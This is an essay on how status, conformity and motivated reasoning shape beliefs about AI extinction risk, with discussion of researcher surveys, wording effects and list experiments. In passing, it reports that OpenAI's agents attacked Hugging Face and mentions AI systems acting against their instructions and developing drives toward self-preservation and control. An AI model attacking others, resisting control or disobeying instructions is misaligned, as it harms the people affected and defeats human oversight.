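# Social status and motivated reasoning in beliefs about AI risk

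## Status, conformity and fear of looking naive as sources of belief

People may base their beliefs about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) on things that bear on whether those beliefs are true, such as arguments, experiments, accident records and expert judgement. They can also have social reasons, because holding a belief may earn them respect, keep a friendship easy or spare them ridicule. Psychologists have studied these social reasons since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly on subjects other than AI, and their work offers a way to examine how much such reasons explain what someone thinks about AI.

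AI risk claims are specific statements about harm from AI. The example used throughout this discussion is "AI will cause human extinction this century with a probability above 5%." It concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A person's credence in a claim is the probability they give it. Someone whose credence in extinction from AI this century is 8% accepts the example and someone at 1% rejects it, although both expect humanity to survive the century.

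### One claim, two people

Suppose that Ruth accepts the claim and Daniel rejects it, though neither has examined an argument. Ruth's friends work at organisations that try to prevent AI disasters, and the people she admires treat extinction as a real possibility. If she gave it a very low probability, they would think she had not thought about it. Daniel writes software at a firm where the senior engineers laugh at talk of killer machines, and he would lose standing if he took such talk seriously.

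Both could have reasons of the other kind for the same views. Ruth could cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. This supports Ruth's claim only modestly, because the question was broader than her claim and set no date, and the median only equals her threshold. Still, it is evidence against a credence near zero.

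Daniel could use an argument from *Will AI kill us all*, by the mathematician Klainerman (2026), against the best-known route to catastrophe, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, at an accelerating pace. Klainerman grants that existing systems already improve parts of their own machinery, but denies that improving components under human direction amounts to a self-sustaining process. He compares the problem to the laboratory synthesis of life, where chemists have made many of the parts but cannot assemble a working cell. The comparison proves little by itself, and AI might do enormous harm without any runaway improvement. But if the argument holds, one path to extinction is less likely, which is a reason to lower one's credence in extinction.

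Real people usually have both kinds of reason at once. Klainerman's essay also contains the remark that AI developers see superintelligence partly as a "cool doomsday scenario". That remark makes the fear look silly, but it doesn't make the feared outcome less probable or weaken the argument about components. Ruth's belief may likewise be true even if she adopted it from her friends. Its social origin matters to someone else deciding whether her opinion is evidence, but it doesn't change the probability of extinction.

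### The three social motives

Three social motives are relevant to beliefs about AI risk: the wish for status, the wish to be accepted and the wish to be known for good judgement. They are distinct from the wish to be right and the wish to earn money.

Status is one source of belief. It means the respect and deference that a person gets from a particular group, and a person may favour a belief because it raises that respect. Groups differ in what they respect, so a statement that wins someone a hearing among friends could lose them one among engineers. People can gain attention and support by warning about AI risk, not only by dismissing it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of risking human extinction in a race towards self-improving superintelligence. Klainerman recounts that his thread drew more than 170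 million views within days and that researchers at Anthropic backed his warning. Attention is not the same as respect, however, and the episode does not reveal what Coxon wanted.

Conformity is the wish to believe, or to be seen to believe, what one's peers believe. Someone seeking status may adopt an unusual view to stand out, whereas a conformist avoids standing out and may want only to remain a member of the group. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) lists status, trust and membership among the things people can lose by changing their minds, and notes that people may keep a false belief that brings acceptance and resist a true one that carries stigma.

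People who fear looking naive want to protect a reputation for good judgement, so what they say depends on which mistake their audience finds more embarrassing. One such mistake is to take science fiction seriously, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey of expert opinion, noted that in some quarters people ignored the risks of superintelligent AI or "considered [them] science fiction". *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) examined this fear in ten studies with 5,342 participants, including AI researchers. People were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected that, if nothing happened, others would think them alarmist and blame them for the waste. They were more reluctant when they would be the only one warning and when the risk was speculative, and extinction from AI is a highly speculative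 risk. The essay *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* describes the same pressure from inside the debate. It suggests that people who see real dangers may keep quiet for fear that a false alarm would damage their movement's credibility, and it disputes that a single mistaken warning would be shameful.

Among people who expect disaster, a calm person can also look complacent, as if they had not understood the danger. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments speakers give about AI risk, six speakers attributed the neglect of safety to complacency and denial, while two attributed the fear of AI to fiction and culture and one to status anxiety. These numbers are too small to show which kind of accusation is more common. The experiments by Caviola and colleagues concern the fear of seeming alarmist and do not show how strongly people fear seeming complacent. Determining whether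 this motive pushes a given person toward or away from concern therefore requires knowing that person's audience.

### How a wish shapes a conclusion

A social motive could make people lie, but it probably works more often through motivated reasoning, in which what a person wants to conclude shapes the conclusion they reach, often without their noticing. The standard account is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, which distinguishes two goals in reasoning. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Both goals influence which memories, beliefs and rules of inference the person uses. An accuracy goal favours those that seem most appropriate, and a directional goal favours those most likely to yield the wanted result.

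In Kunda's account, people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for supporting material and may combine what they find into new theories. They search only part of what they know, and don't realise that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe this. The wish may affect only which question a person asks. Daniel asks himself whether the fear of AI is overblown and remembers, perhaps accurately, predictions of doom that failed. Ruth asks whether AI is dangerous and remembers, perhaps just as accurately, systems that did what their makers had not intended.

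Kunda emphasised what people find when they search for an answer, though she allowed that they may also stop early. Popular versions of her theory add that people stop looking once they have the answer they want, an idea that belongs to related accounts she discusses. The economist Herbert Simon held that people end a search at the first option that is good enough, and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski held that goals determine when a line of thought "freezes". On Kunda's view, a person can work through the evidence in depth and still be biased, so a long and careful case is not the sign of honesty it would be if motivated reasoners always stopped early.

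In one of Kunda's own experiments, subjects read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the health risks as serious. Men showed no such difference, though they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. Readers thus doubted the article more when its conclusion threatened them. In a related study that Kunda ran with a colleague, threatened readers rated the research methods lower but still rated the stronger parts above the weaker ones. Kunda concluded that people come to believe what they want only as far as they can find reasons for it, and that they often have to accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong.

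Kunda called the case for the mechanism "by no means ironclad", since most of the support for biased memory search was indirect. Many experiments also have another possible explanation, which is that people may reject a finding because it conflicts with what they already had reason to believe. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a comparison group like the men in the caffeine study. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), keeps Kunda's basic distinction and reports that much remains unsettled, including what triggers motivated reasoning. Kunda thought any wish about the outcome was enough. A later proposal is that a wish has this effect to the degree that the belief matters to a person's identity. If so, motivated reasoning about AI risk should be strongest in people whose careers or friendships center on building AI or warning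 about it, and weak in people with only a passing opinion.

### Following others for acceptance and for evidence

Ruth and Daniel both agree with the people around them, which is not necessarily a fault. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) separated two processes that earlier experimenters had lumped together as "group" influence. Normative influence is going along with others to be accepted or to avoid ridicule, while informational influence is doing so because their view is evidence about the world.

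Normative and informational influence usually occur together, but each can occur alone. Normative influence can lead a person to say what the group says while privately disbelieving it. Informational influence can lead him to accept the judgement of an opponent he has no wish to please. To show that informational influence need not involve belonging, Deutsch and Gerard imagined someone who judges which of two lines is longer and then gets a different answer from a measuring instrument that has never been wrong in his experience. He would be right to reconsider. Other people are less reliable, but everyone learns from childhood that their perceptions are often good evidence, especially when they are competent and want to answer correctly. Daniel is reasoning well if he defers to the senior engineers because they understand how AI systems work, but not if he defers because they would laugh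 at him, and he may be unable to say which it is. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, where students judged the lengths of lines, anonymity reduced the influence of other people's wrong answers but did not remove it.

Two of their hypotheses apply directly to AI. The first is that people who are less certain of their own judgement are more open to both kinds of influence, which the results supported. The second is that informational influence weakens as people become less certain that the others know. Deutsch and Gerard had no data on the second, but it is hard to dispute as a rule for reasoning. On a subject where nearly everyone is unsure, a newcomer who sees that her peers are guessing should give their opinion little weight as evidence. But she wants their acceptance as much as ever, and her own view is too tentative to hold against that wish. Agreement formed under these conditions probably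 owes more to the wish for acceptance than agreement about something the group can check does.

### Why AI risk gives these motives room

A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but nobody can settle a claim about the risk of human extinction this century by waiting. Survival until 2100 is compatible with a true risk of 6%, and if extinction came, no one would be left to admit they had been wrong. People still award reputations for good judgement, and with no results to go by, they rely on how sensible an opinion sounds to them.

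Expert opinion on AI risk varies so widely that it does little to narrow what a person might believe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of the probability of "doom" that range from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The estimates differ partly because some of these people mean extinction and others mean permanent disempowerment, but there is also real disagreement. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Field writes that the debate has begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults.

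Opinion in that survey also varied with occupation. On a five-point scale, where 5 meant strong agreement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry experts 3.57. Social motives would produce such a gap, but so would a selection effect, because worried people choose to work on safety. Differences in knowledge could also produce it, since the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts and the most concerned knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The range of answers does show that almost any position has a credentialled defender, which makes it easy to meet Kunda's requirement that people be able to justify what they want to believe.

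An individual's mistaken belief about AI risk also has little effect on what happens to them. A driver who misjudges a bend suffers for it at once, but Ruth's estimate of the chance of extinction has almost no effect on whether it happens. If she is wrong, she will share the consequences equally with those who were right, but she feels her friends' opinion of her this week. The same is true of Daniel. It is much less true of an executive who decides whether to release a model or a legislator who drafts a rule, because their errors affect the outcome. They also tend to have more money and reputation at stake, so the greater consequences of their errors do not guarantee more accurate judgment.

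Evidence still limits how far beliefs about AI risk can follow fashion. The claim about extinction rests on smaller claims, many of which can be tested within years. Müller and Bostrom reported a median estimate of an even chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive around 2040 to 2050. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including at producing new conjectures and definitions. Klainerman thinks the prediction irresponsible and expects the major new ideas in AI to keep coming from humans for the foreseeable future, so at least one of them is likely to be embarrassed. Facts already constrain Klainerman's position. He accepts that many of the proofs AI systems have recently produced are correct, and disputes only what follows from them. People who said an AI system could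 not cause harm or act against its instructions have to account for it when one does, and people who predicted a disaster by a certain date have to explain why it did not happen.

Deutsch and Gerard observed that normative influence can support independent judgement if the group expects its members to report what they see. If a group respects people for recording forecasts and admitting errors, members who want status have a reason to be accurate. Even in such a group, checking a forecast against the outcome tests only one premise of the AI extinction claim.

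To judge how far social motives explain a belief about AI risk, whether the belief is fear or dismissal, one can proceed in this order:

1. Establish what the person or group believes: the exact claim, the credence, and whether private and stated belief agree.
2. Work out what the belief earns or costs among the people whose opinion matters to its holder.
3. Test for conformity and for biased reasoning.
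4. Weigh the agreement of others, and the testimony of individuals, as evidence.
5. Put the same questions to oneself.

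## Finding out what people believe about AI risk

To explain why Ruth accepts the extinction claim, or why Daniel rejects it, we first need to know what each of them believes. Conversation rarely makes this clear, because people who call themselves worried or unworried about AI may have in mind lost jobs, fake videos or the end of humanity. An observer who guesses wrong will look for the motive behind a belief the person doesn't hold.

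### Splitting the claim

"AI risk" covers at least five kinds of claim, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others:

- Capability: AI systems will be able to do every intellectual task that people can do.
- Timing: they will be able to do this before 2040.
- Control: the people who build such systems will be unable to correct them or switch them off.
- Harm: if people lose control, humanity will die out, and not merely suffer damage from which it recovers.
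- Policy: governments should stop companies from building such systems.

Suppose Ruth gives a 90% chance that AI reaches this level of capability during the century, a 30% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 30% chance that the loss of control kills everyone. Her credence in extinction by this route is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 8%. Daniel's is just under 1%, which he could have reached in more than one way. He might give only a 10% chance that AI becomes this capable but agree with Ruth on the other two estimates (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9%). Or he might agree with her on the first two but give only a 3% chance that losing control would kill everyone (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.8%).

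The difference matters to anyone who suspects Daniel of bias. If he doubts the capability, an impressive new AI system ought to raise his credence, and it would be suspicious if it didn't. If he already expects the capability and doubts only that it would be fatal, the same system gives him little reason to change his credence.

A person's estimate of AI risk can depend heavily on the period it covers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called the risk from present models low but put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Someone who quoted only one of these views could present him as a sceptic or a doomsayer.

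Support for a policy doesn't reliably show whether someone believes the other four claims. Common Dreams reported a poll of more than 1,300 likely US voters in which 68% backed a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Some of those supporters may expect extinction, but others may want to protect jobs or dislike technology companies. A person can also accept the extinction claim and oppose a pause, for example because they think less careful developers abroad would continue.

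Two people who use the same word may be making different claims. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% probability of "catastrophic" outcomes by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so an expert could expect several catastrophes and still think extinction very unlikely.

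"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) causes a similar problem because surveys define it differently. Field defined it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, and 22.3% said that AGI already existed. Someone who says that AGI exists in this sense has not thereby agreed that AI is better at research than the best human scientists.

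### Where the two sides part ways

Splitting claims by hand works for one or two people. In *Why They Disagree*, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong tried something similar for a whole public debate. The September 2026 version covers the guests of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme about science and technology, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately extracted each guest's arguments about AI, and a third compared their work with the source and settled on a final version. This produced 1,943 conclusions with their supporting premises.

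Koçak and her colleagues sorted the premises into five types: definitional (what a word means), factual (what is true now), forecast (what will be true), causal (what leads to what) and evaluative (what is desirable). About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker left unstated. The models filled in the missing premises on the assumption that the speaker meant to be coherent.

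Their main example contrasts LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates of the risk of doom are at opposite ends of the range. LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that developers can manage them step by step. He forecasts that AI systems that try to manipulate people will have to get past those people's own AI assistants, which will be at least as clever. He adds that countermeasures have followed every earlier technological breakthrough, and that AI advances will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system, and he says existential risks allow no second chance. He compares such a guarantee to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more.

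Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do at present. The analysis found seven points on which their arguments were incompatible, but four of these would disappear if they agreed on a forecast of whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. They also disagree about the causal question of whether many well-behaved AI systems could make the failure of one recoverable, and about whether the historical record of countermeasures is informative about disasters that allow no recovery.

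Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one, excluding pairs from the same person. Of the 9,182 pairs, 82% had incompatible conclusions. Causal questions made up 40.1% of the underlying disagreements, forecasts 25.7%, facts about the present 19.0%, and values 11.1%. By comparison, forecasts were only 10.7% of the premises, while facts about the present were 38.6%.

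One objection is that speakers tend not to state their values, so an analysis of transcripts could miss a moral conflict. Koçak and her colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated values, and that a separate project in which opposing experts argued for months also traced the disagreement to differences over forecasts and causes. A more practical limitation is that language models did most of the analysis. Two human reviewers checked 200 extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, but this check did not cover the later sorting of disagreements. The speakers were also all guests on one podcast, and they are an unusual group.

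These results don't rule out a large role for social motives. If motivated reasoners need a justification, as Kunda held, they should prefer premises that are hard to check, and forecasts are harder to check than present facts. But honest people who lack evidence about the future would also disagree about forecasts. The method can't be used to tell the two groups apart, and its inventors don't claim that it can. They warn that they analyse the reasoning people express, which may differ from the private reasoning that produced their opinions.

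One of their own findings shows why the warning matters. Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 against 5.47. The researchers suggest that pessimists on this podcast may have felt they had to argue at greater length, in which case the length of their arguments was partly a response to the audience.

### What people think, say and do

People under normative influence may say things in public that don't match their private beliefs. Jacob Coxon claimed this about his former employers. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as writing that executives at AI companies "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. This is one man's testimony about unnamed people, given as he resigned in protest. The gap he describes is plausible, but his testimony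 cannot establish how common it is.

Academics may also understate their expectations because their field discourages speculation. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes several "AI winters", when researchers had a bad reputation for promising more than they could deliver. The field responded by valuing rigorous results over predictions. An academic who declines to discuss superintelligence may therefore think it unlikely, or may think it likely but follow the custom of not speculating.

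People can also overstate their fears. An employee who says that the company's product might end the world implies that it is powerful, which could be good for business. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong, who works at Google DeepMind, told interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. Neither remark is enough to establish what any particular employee believes.

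What people do doesn't always show whether they believe what they say about AI. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* mentions AI researchers who say, when asked, that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but who otherwise seem to live as before. They may not really believe it. They may also believe it but see nothing useful to do about it, or they may never have connected the belief with their own plans. Someone with Ruth's credence of about 8% still has good reason to pay into a pension, so paying into one is not a sign of insincerity.

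People with similar beliefs about AI risk can act in opposite ways, so staying at an AI laboratory doesn't show that someone is unworried. SMARTmania describes interviews with current and former employees of AI laboratories in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

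Action is better evidence of belief when the belief clearly affects what the person should do and being wrong would hurt them. For example, if a researcher says that AI will do most programming within three years, the career she chooses for her own son is better evidence of whether she believes it. For most people, the extinction claim creates no comparable choice. Usually, the best an observer can do is ask the person for a probability and a date, compare what they say to different audiences, and ask them to explain any discrepancy.

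### Four surveys of AI researchers

Surveys are the usual way to find out what groups believe. Field's questionnaire is one example. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger one, run by a team at University College London. The research organisation AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey, the one that Ruth could cite. AI Impacts carried out the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the results.

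| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | No date stated | 111 | About 10% | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% or 78% agree |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 20 June to 22 July 2024 | 4,260, of whom 3,718 answered this question | 7.6% | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4% name existential risk |
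| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,321 answered this question | About 15% | How probable is it that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, as told by Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

Field gives 78% in his abstract and 77% in his results. The same people could have produced both his figure and the 3.4% from London, though the two are so far apart that they seem to come from different professions. Journalists and campaigners could easily cite Field's figure as evidence that nearly all experts fear catastrophe, or the London figure as evidence that almost none do.

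Field asked whether people agreed with a statement, while the London team asked them to name their greatest worry. A researcher might think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is almost certain to flood the next election with fabricated videos. She could agree that her colleagues should be concerned about catastrophe and still name misinformation as her main worry. If every AI researcher thought as she does, 100% would agree with Field's statement and 0% would name catastrophe as their greatest worry in the London survey.

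Field's statement is also easy to agree with. It says only that researchers "should be concerned", not that a catastrophe is likely, and it doesn't define "catastrophic". In the same sample, 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because people can overstate a risk that still deserves concern.

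Other answers from Field show that a single headline figure leaves out much of what people believe. Of his experts, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% agreed that people could always turn off an AI system that behaved badly. Yet 51% thought that sufficiently advanced systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. A person's answer to one of these questions does not reliably predict their answers to the others.

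Field recruited most of his safety researchers from the fellowship programme that funded his work, but this can explain little of the high level of concern. Safety researchers were only about 9% of the sample, and even if all of them agreed that researchers should be concerned, roughly three-quarters of everyone else must have agreed too.

The London figure also needs careful reading, because O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the written answers by hand into about fifty categories, and existential risk was just one of them. Another 4.0% of the answers concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will follow human values and remain under human direction. Smaller shares mentioned advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Counting all of these as worries about losing control of AI would give a total of at most 12%, and less if some answers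 fell into two categories. By comparison, 10.6% of the answers concerned malicious use.

Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about control or alignment. She still concludes that such fears were a small part of the whole, which is fair on her data. Most AI researchers who answered in the summer of 2024 were not thinking mainly about extinction, but the question did not measure how probable they thought it was.

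### The effect of wording

Critics have objected to how AI Impacts asked for probabilities. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, an assumption not every researcher accepts. Dietterich argued that almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

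Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and conceals how uncertain they are.

Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, answered that it matters whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. AI Impacts also points out in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that it asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four different ways. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three of the versions and 10% for the fourth.

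This reply rules out the possibility that one badly chosen phrase produced the result. It doesn't fully answer Dietterich, because all four versions ask about extinction. A person who has never considered a danger may feel that answering 0% would be arrogant and write 5% instead. Dietterich's complaint about built-in assumptions applies to other parts of the questionnaire, but not to the best-known version of this question, which doesn't ask respondents to assume that superhuman machines will arrive.

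The London question is also slanted. Because it allows only one worry, it favours harms that people already see around them over harms that are improbable but enormous. Grace's organisation concentrates on existential risk, and the London team recommends that policymakers turn from speculative future risks to present ones. Each group asked a question that suited its interests. Both sets of answers are still worth keeping, but their slants are a reason to quote the question alongside any number.

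AI Impacts has documented how strongly wording can affect answers. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about the automation of every occupation, they gave 2098. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the two dates ought to be close together. According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know exactly why they are 56 years apart. Anyone who wants to show that experts expect powerful AI soon, or that they expect it late, can cite a genuine result from the same survey.

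Changes over time also require caution. The median credence in extinction or similar disempowerment doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave an answer of 10% or more. If two or three in a hundred of those respondents had answered slightly lower, the median would have been under 10%. There was probably some real change, but less than the doubling suggests.

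The answers are also old. Respondents gave them in December 2024, well before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and before Coxon resigned. In the more recent Cybernews survey, from October 2026, 30.4% of researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. In the same survey, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. With only 103 respondents, each of these percentages could easily be off by nine points by chance, so the survey cannot show whether opinion has changed since 2024.

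### Who answers

In the four larger surveys, between 85% and 92% of the people invited did not reply. The London response rate of 7.6% includes people who began the questionnaire without finishing it; only 5,318 of 99,516, or about 5%, completed it.

A low response rate can bias a survey's results if the subject affects who replies. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the questionnaire. In response to a related worry, AI Impacts says that 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 got to the end. That is good evidence that the questions about extinction did not make people quit partway through, but it doesn't cover people who deleted the invitation.

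Nonresponse could have a large effect. Of the nearly 20,000 researchers invited to the December 2024 survey, about 760 gave a probability of 10% or more, which was 51% of those who answered. If the people who didn't respond were half as likely to give such an answer, the share among all the researchers invited would be about 28%. Nobody knows whether they differ by that much, or in which direction.

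Other kinds of selection may have the opposite effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, though someone who expects AI to become very powerful might also fear it more. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who ignored her survey invitation, told Scientific American that she doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work, and that she suspected junior researchers with emptier inboxes were more likely to respond. Portfolio notes that the 2024 survey probably had too few people from the leading AI companies, because AI Impacts found its respondents through academic publications and those companies now publish less.

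*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* reports an extreme case of selection. People who had come to hear a discussion of AI and extinction answered an adapted version of the extinction question before it began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The organisers had altered the wording a little and more than two years had passed, but the obvious difference is that these people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Someone who mostly knows people like them will overestimate how common their fears are. Daniel makes the opposite mistake when he takes the jokes of a few senior engineers for the opinion of his profession.

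### Asking people to guess the answers of others

A survey can measure that kind of misjudgement by asking people both what they think and what they expect their colleagues to think. The NLP Community Metasurvey did this in 2022 with researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Respondents overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that making models larger would solve the field's practical problems. They answered before ChatGPT was released, so their opinions are dated, but the survey's design is still useful. AE Studio, a technology company that also works on AI safety, later used it with alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, and with members of the effective altruism movement, which seeks the most effective ways of doing good.

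Suppose 40% of the engineers at Daniel's firm say anonymously that they accept the extinction claim, but guess, on average, that only 10% of their colleagues do. Many of them would then be keeping quiet about a fairly common opinion, a situation known as pluralistic ignorance. At an organisation that works to prevent AI disasters, the hidden opinion might be that the danger is small.

A survey on a different subject shows that such a gap has more than one possible cause. University of Chicago researchers anonymously surveyed 338 undergraduates about AI tools such as ChatGPT. Sixty per cent said they used them, and 90% believed the average student did, according to KQED's *Is Everyone Using AI?* The researchers suspect that students underreport their own use out of shame. In a separate survey of 98 undergraduates, respondents said that admitting to AI use was like admitting that you were lazy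 or could not do the work alone. Such underreporting would be an example of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, which can affect even anonymous answers.

The researchers' alternative explanation is that students report their own AI use truthfully but overestimate how much others use it. People talk about ChatGPT and leave it open on their screens, so its use is easier to notice than its absence. Public debate about AI risk could mislead people in the same way, since those with strong opinions are more likely to post about it.

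A third possibility is that the question's wording explains the gap. If 60% of students use AI, then the typical student does use it, and the 90% who said so were right. The two figures would differ even if every student were honest and well informed. To measure misperception, the researchers would have to ask what percentage of students use AI and compare the average guess with the true share. For the same reason, "What percentage of your colleagues accept this claim?" is a better question about AI risk than "Do most of your colleagues accept it?"

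Anonymity helps people admit embarrassing things. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), more than a quarter of students admitted in an anonymous survey that they had used AI to cheat, but only one of the 15 who were offered an interview about it accepted. Some of the others may have been busy. An anonymous survey also can't measure how many students cheated but denied it.

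### List experiments

When researchers suspect that people are hiding a belief, one way to measure it is to infer it from their answers to less direct questions. *Academics and Generative AI* (2025) asked 214 university teachers practical questions about their use of AI and inferred their attitudes from the pattern of answers, because a question such as "Is AI necessary?" invites people to say what sounds acceptable. The weakness of this approach is that the researchers have to decide what the pattern means.

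A list experiment needs less interpretation. The researcher randomly divides people into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, for example that they drink coffee every day or have visited Japan. The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as the extinction claim. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. Someone who answers "three" has not revealed which three, so agreeing with the sensitive statement does not affect how others see them.

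Because the lists were assigned at random, the groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often on average. Any difference between their mean counts must come from the sensitive statement. Suppose the mean is 1.9 for the short list and 2.4 for the long one. The difference of 0.5 implies that 50% of people accept the extinction claim. If only 35% of a third group accept it when asked directly, 15% of people appear to be hiding their agreement.

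Before relying on the 15-point gap, researchers should check how easily chance could have produced it. Suppose that each of the three groups has 500 people and that the counts have a standard deviation of 1, meaning that individual answers typically lie about one statement away from the mean. The standard error of the difference between the two lists, a measure of how much it would vary from one sample to another, is √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.063. The direct question has a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65/500), or about 0.021. The standard error of the 15-point gap combines the two and is √(0.063² + 0.021²), or about 0.067. The gap of 0.15 is therefore about 2.2 standard errors.

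The gap is more than two standard errors from zero, so it narrowly counts as statistically significant by the usual convention. But its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 percentage points, so concealment could be trivial or could involve more than a quarter of the group. The method keeps individual answers secret, but it is less precise than asking directly because the answers about coffee and Japan add random variation unrelated to AI. A list experiment would need about 4,400 people in each of its two groups to estimate the share of believers as precisely as 500 direct answers do.

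The method also assumes that people answer the harmless items the same way whether or not the sensitive one is on the list, and that they count honestly. Anyone who agrees with all five statements reveals their view on the sensitive one by answering "five", so a careful designer picks harmless statements that hardly anyone would accept together. Some respondents may also find the sensitive statement so conspicuous that they avoid any number that might hint that they agree with it.

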